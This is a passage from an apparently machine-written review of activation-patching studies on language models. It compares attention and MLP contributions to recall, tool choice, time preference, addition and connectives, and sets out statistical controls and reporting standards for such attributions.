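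The wrong-person values could have affected these results, so the researchers repeated the search with the name's own latest state in the skipped layers. The main paths hardly changed, with an average length of 5.88 in Llama instead of 5.91. The alternative paths kept roughly the same length but ended later, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. The number of steps therefore looks more stable than the depth at which the alternative paths end.

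In another test, the researchers kept the correct final state of the main path in the layers above it and put the wrong person's values in every earlier layer. Llama still gave the right answer for 55.5% of facts, and Qwen for 44%. For the other facts, later tokens also needed to read the name at earlier points along the path. In about 15% of all paths, these tokens needed correct information from the first layer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the model finishes retrieving the fact at the name and then copies the result to the end.

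Much of the original account still holds. In both models, the necessary processing of the name takes several layers and usually finishes in the early or middle ones, much as Meng and colleagues proposed. Their conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable looks partly right, because different sets of layers can produce the same answer. But it is too strong, since skipping a needed layer within a given path loses the answer. The results give the least support to the idea that a particular fact resides in one layer or a fixed band of layers. Hochman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this also explains the editing results, because an edit could work by changing any necessary step, wherever the fact is.

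The study provides less evidence about MLPs. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading", but they patched whole layers, so skipping a layer removed both its attention output and its MLP output. Their results are evidence against the "specific layers" part of that view, but they don't show how much attention and MLPs each contribute. Repeating the search while skipping only the attention outputs, or only the MLP outputs, would address that question directly.

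## Which sublayers matter for tool choice, time preference and arithmetic

Unlike factual recall, where the model has to supply information missing from the prompt, many tasks only require it to choose between options the prompt lists. Several studies from 2026 patched attention and MLP outputs on such tasks, and another examined addition. Attention outputs in the middle of the network often had the largest effects, but the difference between attention and MLP effects depended heavily on what the researchers patched and how they scored the results.

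### Choosing a tool

Language models can send emails or check the weather by writing the name of a tool, which another program then runs. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models pick one tool from a list. Each prompt lists the tools, gives a request such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and begins the answer, so that the next token starts the tool's name. The patching experiments used Gemma 3 4B (34 blocks) and Qwen 3 4B (36 blocks).

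#### Single heads against whole MLPs

The researchers first ran the model on a request for one tool and replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP with its output from a request for another tool. They measured how much the logit of the original tool's first token changed and averaged the results over 10 pairs of tools.

| | Gemma heads | Gemma MLPs | Qwen heads | Qwen MLPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
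| Number of components | 272 | 34 | 1,152 | 36 |
| Total effect | 73.3 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| Average effect | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.022 | 0.094 |
| Strongest component | 6.48 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Strongest five, added up | 16.1 | 6.8 | 1.45 | 1.49 |

Attention heads account for 80% of the summed effect in Gemma and 88% in Qwen, but they outnumber MLPs by 8 to 1 in Gemma and 32 to 1 in Qwen. The average MLP has 1.94 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. Because a larger group tends to have a larger total, Wu and colleagues compare the strongest members of each group. The strongest heads have much larger effects than the strongest MLPs in Gemma and about the same effects in Qwen.

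This still compares one head with a whole MLP. If attention's effect is spread across the 32 heads in a Qwen block, patching any one head will change little, even if patching the block's whole attention output has a strong effect.

#### Whole outputs at different positions

A second experiment patched whole attention and MLP outputs. For each model, the researchers used 16 pairs of prompts that had the same number of tokens and differed only in the request. They copied outputs from the corrupted run into the clean run, either at every token that differed or at the final token. The score is the share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs that the patch closes. Wu and colleagues call this score recovery, although this is a noising experiment and the formula is the one given earlier for loss. The table numbers blocks from 0.

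| Model and block | Attention, request tokens | MLP, request tokens | Attention, final token | MLP, final token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 0 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, 17 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, 23 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Gemma, 33 (last) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.24 |
| Qwen, 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
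| Qwen, 35 (last) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.24 |

In the first experiment, Qwen's strongest head and strongest MLP had equally large effects. Here, block 24's attention output closes 41% of the gap and its MLP output closes 3%. Qwen's attention therefore looks much more important when all the heads in a block are patched together.

Gemma's results also differ between the two experiments. Two heads in block 17 had the largest effects in the first, but in the second, that block's whole attention output closes only 11% of the gap, compared with 44% for block 23. This may be because the first experiment counts any change in the original tool's logit, even if every other tool's logit changes by the same amount, while the second counts only changes in the difference between the two tools' logits.

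The early effects occur at the request tokens. In Qwen, replacing either the attention or the MLP output of block 0 at these tokens closes nearly the whole gap. Wu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because the patch almost replaces one request with the other. As in GPT-2 small, later blocks seem to identify these tokens mainly from what block 0 adds.

The two models differ in which part of block 0 matters. In Gemma, patching the attention output has almost no effect, while patching the MLP output closes about a third of the gap, with wide variation between pairs. In Qwen, patching the attention output is enough when the MLP is allowed to recompute its own output. Choe and colleagues found a similar early attention effect for facts in Qwen 2.5, so the effect may be a feature of Qwen models that has little to do with recall or tools.

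In Qwen, copying the final token's residual state after block 21 closed 14% of the gap, and copying it after block 23 closed 69%. Most of the choice was therefore recoverable at that token before block 24, although patching block 24's attention output alone closed 41%. These results are compatible because block 24 still computes its output from the patched state. The patch may change where block 24 attends, and part of the 69% would then come through its attention output. Freezing that output during the residual patch would measure that part.

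#### Why the last MLP scores below zero

Copying the last MLP's output from the corrupted run moves the answer *away* from the corrupted run's tool. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the last MLP usually lowering the logit of the tool the model is about to name, which it does in both models.

Suppose the rest of the model gives one tool a lead of 6.2 and the last MLP reduces that lead by 1.2. The corrupted run mirrors the clean one, with the other tool ahead.

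| Run | Rest of the model | Last MLP | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 6.2 | −1.2 | 5.0 |
| Corrupted | −6.2 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| Patched | 6.2 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

The patch removes an MLP output that held back the clean tool and inserts one that holds back its rival. The clean tool's lead grows, and the score is

(5.0 − 7.4) / (5.0 − (−5.0)) = −0.24

The measurements support this explanation. In unpatched runs, the last MLP's output narrowed the gap between the two tools in 27 of 32 cases in Gemma and 30 of 32 in Qwen. The researchers also calculated how much the change in the MLP's output should directly alter the logit difference. The prediction had the right sign for all 16 pairs in each model, and its median size was 98% of the measured effect in Gemma and 100% in Qwen. Rescaling by the final normalisation therefore contributes little. No sublayer follows the last MLP,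 so none of its effect is mediated.

The last MLP counteracts earlier layers, as the late MLPs in Chinchilla do, so its negative score doesn't mean that it selects the wrong tool. Summing absolute effects would still add 0.24 to the MLP total.

### Short-term and long-term choices

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that handle time. Using two kinds of prompt, they patched Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an updated version of Qwen 3 4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning.

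#### Sorting goals

One kind of prompt describes a goal and asks whether it is short-term or long-term. In one pair, the goals are to cook a warm dinner for the family ("short") and to become a top chef in the city ("long"). This tests whether the model can classify goals by time horizon, not whether it prefers early or late rewards.

The researchers used 160 pairs that the model classified correctly, and each prompt in a pair served once as the clean one. They denoised one output at a time at the final token. The largest attention effect was a recovery of 0.308, at block 24, and the largest MLP effect was 0.131, at block 27. Both occurred when "short" was the right answer. Attention also had clear effects at blocks 21, 26 and 30, and MLPs had smaller effects at blocks 28 and 31.

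The prompts may partly test vocabulary rather than time preference. In 46% of the pairs, the long-term goal involves a career or mastering a skill, often with words such as "top" or "professional". A patch could therefore transfer a signal about ambition that happens to predict "long". Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest comparing goals such as fixing a bike before lunch and fixing old bikes over many years, but did not test this.

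#### The guess about late MLPs

The researchers also measured the log-probability of each answer separately. Copying the clean residual stream at the final token raised the right answer's log-probability and, in the last few blocks, removed nearly all of the wrong answer's advantage. Patching attention outputs mostly raised the right answer's log-probability. At the main attention layers, this increase was usually more than four times as large as the decrease for the wrong answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues guessed that late MLPs were suppressing the wrong answer.

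If one of these MLPs did most of the suppression, patching its output should greatly reduce the wrong answer's log-probability. On a scale where −1 is the full drop between the two runs, the largest reported reduction for a late MLP was only −0.121, at block 27. When "long" was the right answer, patching the MLPs at blocks 27 and 28 slightly raised the wrong answer's log-probability, by 0.078 and 0.045. The MLPs at blocks 27, 28 and 31 mainly raised the right answer's log-probability, as attention did. The researchers abandoned their guess and concluded that the suppression builds up from many small contributions by both attention and MLP sublayers.

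These results are evidence against the idea that one late MLP suppresses the wrong answer by itself. They are weaker evidence about late MLPs as a group, because the experiment patched only one at a time. Patching the MLP outputs of blocks 28 to 35 together would test the group.

The score also makes suppression hard to detect. For example, a simplified model with only two possible answers might have a logit difference of −5 in the corrupted run and +5 in the clean run. A patch that raises the corrupted run's difference to −2 has the following effects.

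| Measure | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Share of the full change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit difference | −5 | −2 | 5 | 30% |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −5.01 | −2.13 | −0.01 | 58% |
| Log-probability of the wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.13 | −5.01 | 2% |

The result is the same whether the patch raises the right answer's logit by 3 or lowers the wrong answer's logit by 3. In the corrupted run, the wrong answer has nearly all the probability and keeps most of it until the logit difference approaches zero. Any moderate patch would therefore seem to promote the right answer without suppressing the wrong one. If the real model was similarly confident, this could explain part of the attention result that prompted the guess. Measuring changes in the two raw logits would better separate promotion from suppression.

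Patching the last MLP, in block 35, instead pushed the model away from "short" when "short" was right and towards "short" when "long" was right. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave the cause open. A counterweight like the one in the tool experiments would produce both effects, since each patch inserts an output that suppresses the right answer, but it wouldn't explain why the largest effects all involved "short".

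#### Effects outside the final token

Patching each output at all 34 token positions at once gave a different ranking of MLPs. Excluding block 0, which mostly reflects the different words in the two prompts, the strongest MLPs were at blocks 18, 8, 10 and 27, followed by 9 and 11. The MLPs at blocks 8 to 11 had no comparable effect at the final token, so they must act at earlier positions. A sweep limited to the final token would have missed them and made MLPs look less important overall.

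The attention ranking was more stable. Blocks 24, 26 and 30 stayed at the top, and block 18 joined them. Block 18 had no large effect at any single position, but its effects added up across positions.

#### Choosing between rewards

The other kind of prompt does concern preference, offering rewards of different sizes after different delays, such as $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years. Using 71 pairs, the researchers patched each output at all positions in both directions and ranked the outputs by the average of the two scores.

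Attention at block 24 again had the largest effect. Attention at block 21 recovered about 0.31, and the late MLPs at blocks 35 and 31 recovered nearly as much, about 0.27 and 0.24. In the goal-sorting prompts, also patched at all positions, the MLP at block 31 recovered only about 0.09 and the one at block 35 had a small negative effect.

Late MLPs therefore matter more for one set of prompts than for the other, even in the same model. The task could be the cause, but the two experiments also differ in their wording and scores. The reward ranking includes noising, which had larger effects than denoising for the leading attention outputs, with a noising score of about 0.56 at block 24. This suggests that the choice depends on several outputs together. To isolate the effect of the task, a study would have to use one patching direction and one score for both sets of prompts.

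### Addition

In an early study of arithmetic, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used causal mediation analysis. They intervened on the activations of individual components and measured changes in predicted probabilities. They compared arithmetic with two other tasks, retrieving a number from the prompt and answering factual questions. If a component matters just as much when the model only repeats a number, its effect on arithmetic is weak evidence that it calculates anything.

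*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) examines three-digit sums in the base version of Llama-3-8B. The prompts have the form "Calculate: a+b =", and each answer is a single token, so one prediction gives the whole sum. Yan patched the residual stream from one prompt into another, using prompts that the model solves correctly, and counted how often the model then gave the first prompt's sum. Yan numbers the model's 32 blocks from 1.

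| Residual stream copied at | After block 16 or earlier | After block 17 or later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The last token | 0% | 100% |
| All other tokens | about 99% | about 0% |

The information that determines the answer therefore moves to the last token around block 17. This change is sharper than in the tool-choice and time-preference experiments, where recovery at the last token built up over several blocks.

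#### When the model stops needing attention

Yan next tested whether the model still needs attention after this point by setting every attention output to zero from a chosen block to the end. In the results table, accuracy is about 0% if the zeroing starts at block 17 and at least 99.9% if it starts at block 18. The paper's text contradicts the table by describing zeroing from block 17 as harmless.

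The table fits the patching results better. After block 16, the other tokens still determine the answer. If attention stops working from block 17 onward, the last token can no longer receive information from them, so accuracy should collapse. The paper numbers the blocks inconsistently, up to 32 in the main text and up to 31 in parts of the appendix, which may have caused the confusion.

The model still answered correctly with all attention zeroed in its last 15 blocks, which is strong evidence that it doesn't need attention there for these sums. A fall in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because it could reflect general damage to the model from zeroing.

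#### What this implies about MLPs

Yan concludes that MLP updates dominate the computation after the answer reaches the last token. With attention removed, only MLPs can change the state there. But Yan never patched or removed an MLP output, so it is unclear whether block 17 supplies an almost finished sum that later MLPs change little, or partial results that they must combine.

Another of Yan's measurements suggests that the later blocks do substantial computation. Yan found a direction in the residual stream representing each possible sum of the two ones digits, and repeated this for different tens digits. At block 17, the directions for the same sum were closely aligned across tens digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means an identical direction). By block 28, this had fallen to 0.41. The model therefore keeps changing how it represents the number after block 17, but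 attention was still active in these runs, so the measurement doesn't show whether the MLPs caused the change.

Zhang and Nanda provide more direct evidence for MLPs' role in adding numbers, because they patched the MLP outputs of GPT-J one at a time at the last token and found a clear peak. Repeating that sweep in blocks 17 to 32 of Llama-3-8B would test Yan's conclusion.

### "So" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied how models distinguish cause from contrast. The model fills a gap in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", where the answer is "able". Replacing "so" with "yet" changes the answer to "unable". The dataset also includes sentences about negative actions, such as breaking rules, where the two answers switch, to prevent the model from relying on the connective alone.

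In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, patching attention outputs changed the answer in early to middle layers at the connective and in later middle layers at the last token. Patching MLP outputs had little effect at either position. The test set had only 30 samples, all sentences that the model completed correctly.

The paper shows these effects as changes in probability, which can exaggerate the difference between attention and MLP outputs. Suppose again that the logit difference is 5 in one run and −5 in the other. A patch that closes 31% of the gap, about as much as the strongest attention output did in the goal-sorting task, lowers the probability of the original answer by 0.12. A patch that closes 13%, as the strongest MLP output did there, lowers it by 0.02. The first effect is 2.4 times as large as the second in logit difference, but about seven times as large in probability.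 MLPs that each contribute a little could therefore look inactive on a plot of probabilities.

Because these experiments also patched one layer at a time, the result is good evidence that no single MLP output carries the contrast between "so" and "yet" at these two positions. But, as in the names task, it doesn't show that the model can do without its MLPs.

Because late patches fail, Bhattacharyya and Wein infer that higher layers mostly pass on a decision the model has already made. This is plausible for single attention outputs, but a late residual patch at the last token can still reverse the decision.

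They also used direct attribution, which can reveal when a sublayer pushes the model towards the same answer equally strongly in both runs. The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to favour "unable" whichever answer was correct. Patching would miss this bias, which can affect how often the model makes mistakes.

### Patterns across the tasks

The most consistent result is that patching attention outputs at the last token has a strong effect in the middle of the network or somewhat later. Some such effect is unavoidable, because the matched prompts end in the same tokens. But the experiments also show that a few blocks account for much of the effect, and which blocks those are.

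The attention output of block 24 in Qwen 3 4B has a large effect on tool choice, goal sorting and reward choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ask whether the block's role in both of their tasks reflects a shared representation of time or a general mechanism for reading out a decision. The tool results favour a general mechanism, since choosing between a weather tool and a music tool does not involve time. This evidence is limited because the two studies used different versions of the model, and each task could depend on different heads within the block. Patching each head in block 24 separately on all three sets of prompts would show whether the same heads affect all three tasks.

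In both Gemma and Qwen, the last MLP opposed the leading answer for tool choice, and the goal-sorting results in Qwen are consistent with this. But on the reward prompts, the same MLP's output was among those that contributed most to the choice, so we can't assume that a model's last MLP always opposes the leading answer.

The other MLP results vary more. Within one Qwen model, the most important MLPs were at blocks 8 to 11 and 18 for some prompts and at blocks 31 and 35 for others. Some MLPs appeared important only when the researchers patched every position. The first block's role also differed between Gemma and Qwen on the same task.

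The contrast with factual recall suggests a possible rule. Attention may contribute most to selecting the answer when the prompt lists the possible answers, as it does for tools, goals and connectives, while MLPs may contribute more when the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, as with facts and sums. The refusal study fits this rule, since MLP outputs raised the refusal readout more than attention did. The reward prompts fit less well because they list both options and still depend on late MLPs. These studies also differ in their models, positions and scores. A fairer test would use one model and compare prompts that list the possible answers with versions that leave them out.

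## Testing and reporting an attribution

A claim such as "late MLPs produce this behaviour" usually starts from a patching sweep in which a few late MLPs had the largest effects. Before accepting the claim, a reader needs to know whether those effects are larger than expected by chance, whether patching attention outputs or other MLPs would have worked as well, and whether the same layers matter just as much for unrelated behaviours.

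### Choosing layers on one set of pairs and measuring on another

The largest effect in a sweep is partly due to chance. If none of a model's 36 MLPs affects the behaviour, and each measured recovery has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest of the 36 recoveries will still average about 0.11. On new pairs, the same MLP's recovery would average zero.

Researchers avoid this by choosing layers on one set of pairs and measuring their effect on another, as the refusal study did. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) chose components using 1,000 examples per task and measured their importance on 200 others. If a researcher widens the window or switches to another token position after seeing the results on the second set, that set has become part of the selection, and the final measurement needs new pairs.

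The two sets also shouldn't share landmarks. If the Eiffel Tower appears in both, an effect specific to that landmark can recur in the second set and look like confirmation. Assigning each landmark to only one set is safer than splitting the pairs at random.

### Comparing with random layers

A claim about any group of layers needs a random control, just as a window patch does. For theirs, Li and Subramani removed random components drawn from outside the chosen set and matched to it in number and type. Their score is

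necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / normal accuracy

If accuracy is normally 90%, and removing the random set lowers it to 60% while removing the chosen set lowers it to 30%, then necessity is (60 − 30) / 90 = 0.33. Without the random control, the whole 60-point drop would have counted as evidence for the chosen set.

Different parts of the claim need different controls.

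| Part of the claim | Comparison |
| --- | --- |
| The effect comes from MLPs | Attention outputs in the same blocks |
| It comes from late layers | The same number of MLPs at other depths |
| It comes from these late layers in particular | Random sets of the same number of late MLPs |

One random set per model, as in the refusal study, is too few. With many sets, the researcher can calculate

p = (1 + random sets that score at least as high) / (1 + all random sets)

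If 4 of 199 random sets match the chosen one, p is 5/200 = 0.025.

The control also needs enough other layers to draw from. Li and Subramani count 234 components in Gemma 2 2B, 26 of which are MLPs. With one of their scoring methods, MLPs made up more than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits, so a circuit with 10% of the model's components (about 23) would contain more than 20 of the 26 MLPs. That leaves too few MLPs for a matched control. When a claim covers most of a family, comparing it with the other family is more informative.

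### Confidence intervals from whole pairs

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on the particular pairs in the test. From 100 pairs, the researcher draws 100 at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the recovery for that sample and repeat the process, say, 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

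Resampling has to draw whole pairs, with all their measurements, because measurements from the same pair tend to be correlated. Suppose a study has 20 pairs with 10 positions each, and the recoveries have a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating them as 200 independent results gives a standard error of 0.2 / √200 = 0.014. If the recoveries within each pair are always equal, there are only 20 independent results, and the standard error is 0.2 / √20 = 0.045, about three times as large. If a pair is patched in both directions, both results should also be kept together. If many pairs share a template, the researcher should resample templates.

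The best way to compare attention with MLPs is to compute the difference between their patching effects in every resample and report an interval for that difference. Separate intervals can overlap even when patching the MLPs has the larger effect on nearly every pair.

### New wordings, both directions and full answers

An interval applies only to prompt pairs like those tested. In the goal-sorting experiment, for instance, more pairs of the same kind would not have separated time horizon from ambition. Repeating the patch on new wordings addresses this, provided the researcher keeps the same layers. The researcher should also run both denoising and noising on the new prompts, since either can miss a layer that the other finds.

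Most patching scores measure the effect on one token, but many claims are about a whole answer. For example, a reply that begins with "I" may continue "can't help with that" or "can explain". Sun and colleagues call single-token scores incomplete for this reason, and they also tested complete answers with IFEval. A program can check whether a model follows this benchmark's instructions, such as writing only in capital letters or using no commas.

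Patching the last MLP at the final prompt token directly affects only the first new token, because no later attention sublayer can carry the change to other positions. Any change in the rest of the answer must come from that first token. To test whether late MLPs produce the whole answer, the researcher has to keep patching during generation, but the clean and corrupted answers soon diverge, so their tokens no longer line up. The researcher can avoid this by copying values from a second model run on the same text. Where that isn't possible, the claim should cover only the first token.

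### Whether the same layers matter for every task

A set of layers can pass all these tests only because the model needs it for almost everything. Li and Subramani examined this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the names task, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions.

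For each example, they scored every attention head and every whole MLP, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They computed the scores with two approximations to patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and RelP changes the rules for computing the gradient. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its 1,000 example circuits. They set these components' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on the held-out examples, then repeated the procedure with single MLP neurons.

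Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they calculated

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
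| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were therefore stable across examples, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred across examples. However, removing the neuron circuit for the names task left accuracy on that task unchanged. The heads and MLPs used only for addition were also an exception, as they were fairly specific. Removing them eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

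The shared components were mostly MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of them were MLPs, half of the model's 28. If the same MLPs matter for sums, names and science questions, finding that they also matter for a seventh task is weak evidence about how the model does that task.

These results may exaggerate the problem for matched patching, because zeroing an output also removes computation that every prompt requires. Replacing outputs with their averages over corrupted prompts gave nearly the same results as zeroing, with a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops. But Li and Subramani did not swap values between paired prompts, so specificity under that test is unknown. They also compared whole MLPs with single heads, which makes it easier for MLPs to reach the top 10%.

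The approximations disagreed about which components belong in a circuit. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task scored 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the list of components more than changing the task did, which is another reason to confirm candidates with exact patches.

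Patching the chosen layers on prompt pairs from an unrelated task is a simple test of specificity. If patching the late MLPs recovers as much on the landmark prompts as on the refusal prompts, those MLPs probably help to produce answers in general. The original finding would still be true, but summarising it as "late MLPs produce refusal" would be misleading.

### Activation effects and a sublayer's own weights

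Even a specific effect doesn't show that the sublayer's weights implement the ability. Suppose instruction tuning makes an early layer output a signal s, and a later MLP doubles its input both before and after tuning. The score is the MLP's output, 2s.

| Run | Signal s | MLP output | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned model | 1 | 2 | |
| Base model | 0 | 0 | |
| Base model with the tuned MLP's output | 0 | 2 | 100% |
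| Base model with the tuned MLP's weights | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Base model with the tuned early layer's weights | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Copying the MLP's output restores the behaviour because that output already includes the effect of the early layer's computation. Tuning never altered the MLP's weights, so copying them changes nothing.

Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching makes this comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. To detect whether the model had registered an instruction, they averaged the difference in the tuned model's residual stream between prompts with and without it, which gave a direction v. They then copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron into the base model and measured how far its state moved towards v:

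weight effect = (patched similarity − base similarity) / (tuned similarity − base similarity)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the effect is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2. For comparison, activations were also copied from the tuned model.

One test of the split between shallow neurons and middle-layer heads used the instruction to write in capitals. Disabling the top heads from the activation experiment badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the top neurons from the weight experiment recovered much more. This fits the idea that the heads gather a signal that earlier neurons produce.

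Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads, and compared them with the neurons that Weight Patching had found directly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap averaged 35% overall and 54% for the best head in each task. They treat this as support for their account. However, both rankings are calculated by multiplying the change in a neuron's weights by a gradient, so neurons that changed a lot during tuning would tend to rank highly in both.

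The method needs two models with the same architecture, one of which shows the ability more strongly. It locates only what training changed between them, so it would miss weights that support the ability in both. It also needs a usable direction v, which Sun and colleagues found for only six kinds of instruction. Testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion one. A gradient approximation takes seconds, but it found only 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model and 49% in the larger.

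Without a suitable second model, patching results can still support the claim that a sublayer's output carries the effect, but not the claim that the sublayer stores or computes the ability.

### Heads, neurons and directions

Once a whole output has passed these tests, a researcher can look inside it. Just as an attention output is a sum over heads, an MLP output is a sum over neurons:

m = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + …

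Here k₁ is the first neuron's activation and w₁ is the vector it writes to the residual stream. Patching one head or neuron replaces one term. This is a smaller version of the same experiment and needs the same controls.

Models may also represent information as a combination of many neurons, in which case no single neuron stands out. A researcher can then patch only a direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch is

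patched = receiving + (v · source − v · receiving) v

The patch copies the source run's value along v and leaves the rest of the activation as it was in the receiving run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patch has the desired effect on the answer.

#### Switching on an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values and then back into x:

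hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the input through to the output. Suppose an input of 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), is patched from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two values equally. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network represents x, but it changed the output only because a difference in the first value made the second nonzero. Patching either value alone would not have changed the output.

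This can happen in MLPs because their neuron activations have dimensions that don't affect their output. In GPT-2 small, this is true of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, because the projection back to the residual stream produces only 768 numbers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the names task to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched the neuron activations of MLP 8, counting from 0, and the residual stream after that block, both at the last token. The score is the share of the logit difference that the patch removes, so a patch that scores 100% gives the two names equal logits.

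| What the patch replaced | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All activations in MLP 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The direction DAS found in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP moved the answer substantially, while patching the entire MLP slightly favoured the original answer. The effect also depended heavily on the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names. They also found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, and argue that this explains why edits can succeed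 in layers that don't hold the fact.

Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two genuine signals that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but think it unlikely to be common. They recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream and checking its effect inside the model as well as on the answer. Patching the whole output is a useful first check, because it inserts a vector that the sublayer really produced.

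#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that a genuine representation can also lie partly in dimensions that later weights ignore, so removing that part is a poor test.

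Their example is the third value in the toy network, which everyone agrees produces the output. After they remove the part that can't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the third value. But they get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining vector shortened. Makelov and colleagues define patches along vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives exactly 5. The toy network can't settle the matter, because it has only one output and the rescaled patch gives 5 for the suspect direction too. The general warning still holds for larger networks.

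Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove half of the logit difference without changing the answer. This is a fair criticism of the score, but the logit difference in the names task is much larger, typically 3.5, and removing 46.7% of it leaves about 1.9. Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts and may have learned only to return the other answer. The names experiment used new names and templates for testing.

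The two sides agree that attention is the sublayer that matters. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the names experiment, the best direction in the stream entering block 8 changed the answer as intended in 11% of cases. The figure was 48% for that block's attention output, about 0% for its MLP output and 69% for the stream leaving the block. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), so the disagreement is probably more about interpretation than about the measurements.

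### What a report must state

- The exact model, how the study numbers its blocks, and where it read and replaced each vector.
- How many matched pairs it used, what differed within each pair, and how many pairs it discarded and why.
- The direction of the patch, the token positions, and any outputs it froze.
- The average clean, corrupted and patched scores, as well as the recovery.
- How it chose the layers, on which pairs, and how many alternatives it tried.
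- The joint effect of the chosen layers, alongside attention and MLP results for the same blocks and positions.
- The number and type of random sets, and the unit it resampled for the intervals.
- The results for new wordings, the other patching direction, an unrelated task and full answers, or a note that it didn't test them.
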